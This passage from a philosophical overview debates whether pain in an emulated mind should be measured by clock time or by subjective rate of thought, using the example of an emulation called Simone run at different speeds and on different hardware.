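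### Pain relative to the person who feels it

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, is one of the longer replies to Mogensen's argument, and responds to the working paper that preceded the 2025 journal version. It agrees that the theory about frames cannot explain why subjective time matters, and defends the theory about the speed of thought. It distinguishes two ideas of welfare. On the first, a person is like a bucket, and their welfare is the amount of good and bad experience in it. On the second, welfare matters because it benefits or harms somebody, so we should measure an experience in relation to the subject who has it.

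The outline in *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time* identifies the subject with a stream of thought and interpretation, and proposes adding up experience along that stream instead of along the clock. If p(t) is how bad a pain is at time t, and r(t) is the rate of thought compared with an ordinary person's, the two totals are

bucket: ∫ p(t) dt  and  subject: ∫ p(t) · r(t) dt

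In a run k times faster than Simone's life, each pain lasts 1/k as long, but r equals k. The bucket total is therefore 1/k as large, while the subject total stays the same. The subject total thus gives defenders of subjective time a formula for the answer they want about Simone.

The formula has awkward results in other cases. It makes a burn three times worse for someone who thinks at three times the usual rate, which Mogensen denied. It also seems to make severe pain matter less in a creature that hardly thinks, unless "thought" includes the processing that produces the pain. If it does, r would need a unit that applies to every kind of mind, and nobody has one. The outline concedes that it may be more natural to identify ourselves with our feelings than with our thoughts.

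Subjective time also matters less if welfare includes more than feelings. If Simone wanted to write a great novel and did so in a fast run, the speed does not make her success 700,000 times less valuable, and a supporter of clock time has no reason to say that it does. The disagreement is mainly about pleasures and pains, which seem to add up over time in a way that achievements do not.

### A slow clock and a slow circuit

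Someone who measures pain by clock time can still deny that every slower run of Simone's life contains more pain. On an ordinary processor, a lower clock rate only lengthens the waits between ticks. If experience occurs only while the machine's states are changing, the slower run contains no more time spent in experience, so her headache is no worse. Mogensen notes that someone who thinks experience stops between ticks might resist the assumption that the runs contain different amounts of clock time. But if a stored state keeps an experience going, the slower run contains more pain, and pausing the machine for 1,000 years during her headache would be a terrible thing to do to her.

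Larger capacitors in an analog emulation would make the changes themselves take longer. Measured in clock time, the emulation's headache would therefore be worse than on a faster chip, even if experience occurs only during change. Measured in subjective time, it would be equally bad on all these machines. Simone would think and feel the same things on all of them, so we cannot determine from the content of her experience which measure is right.
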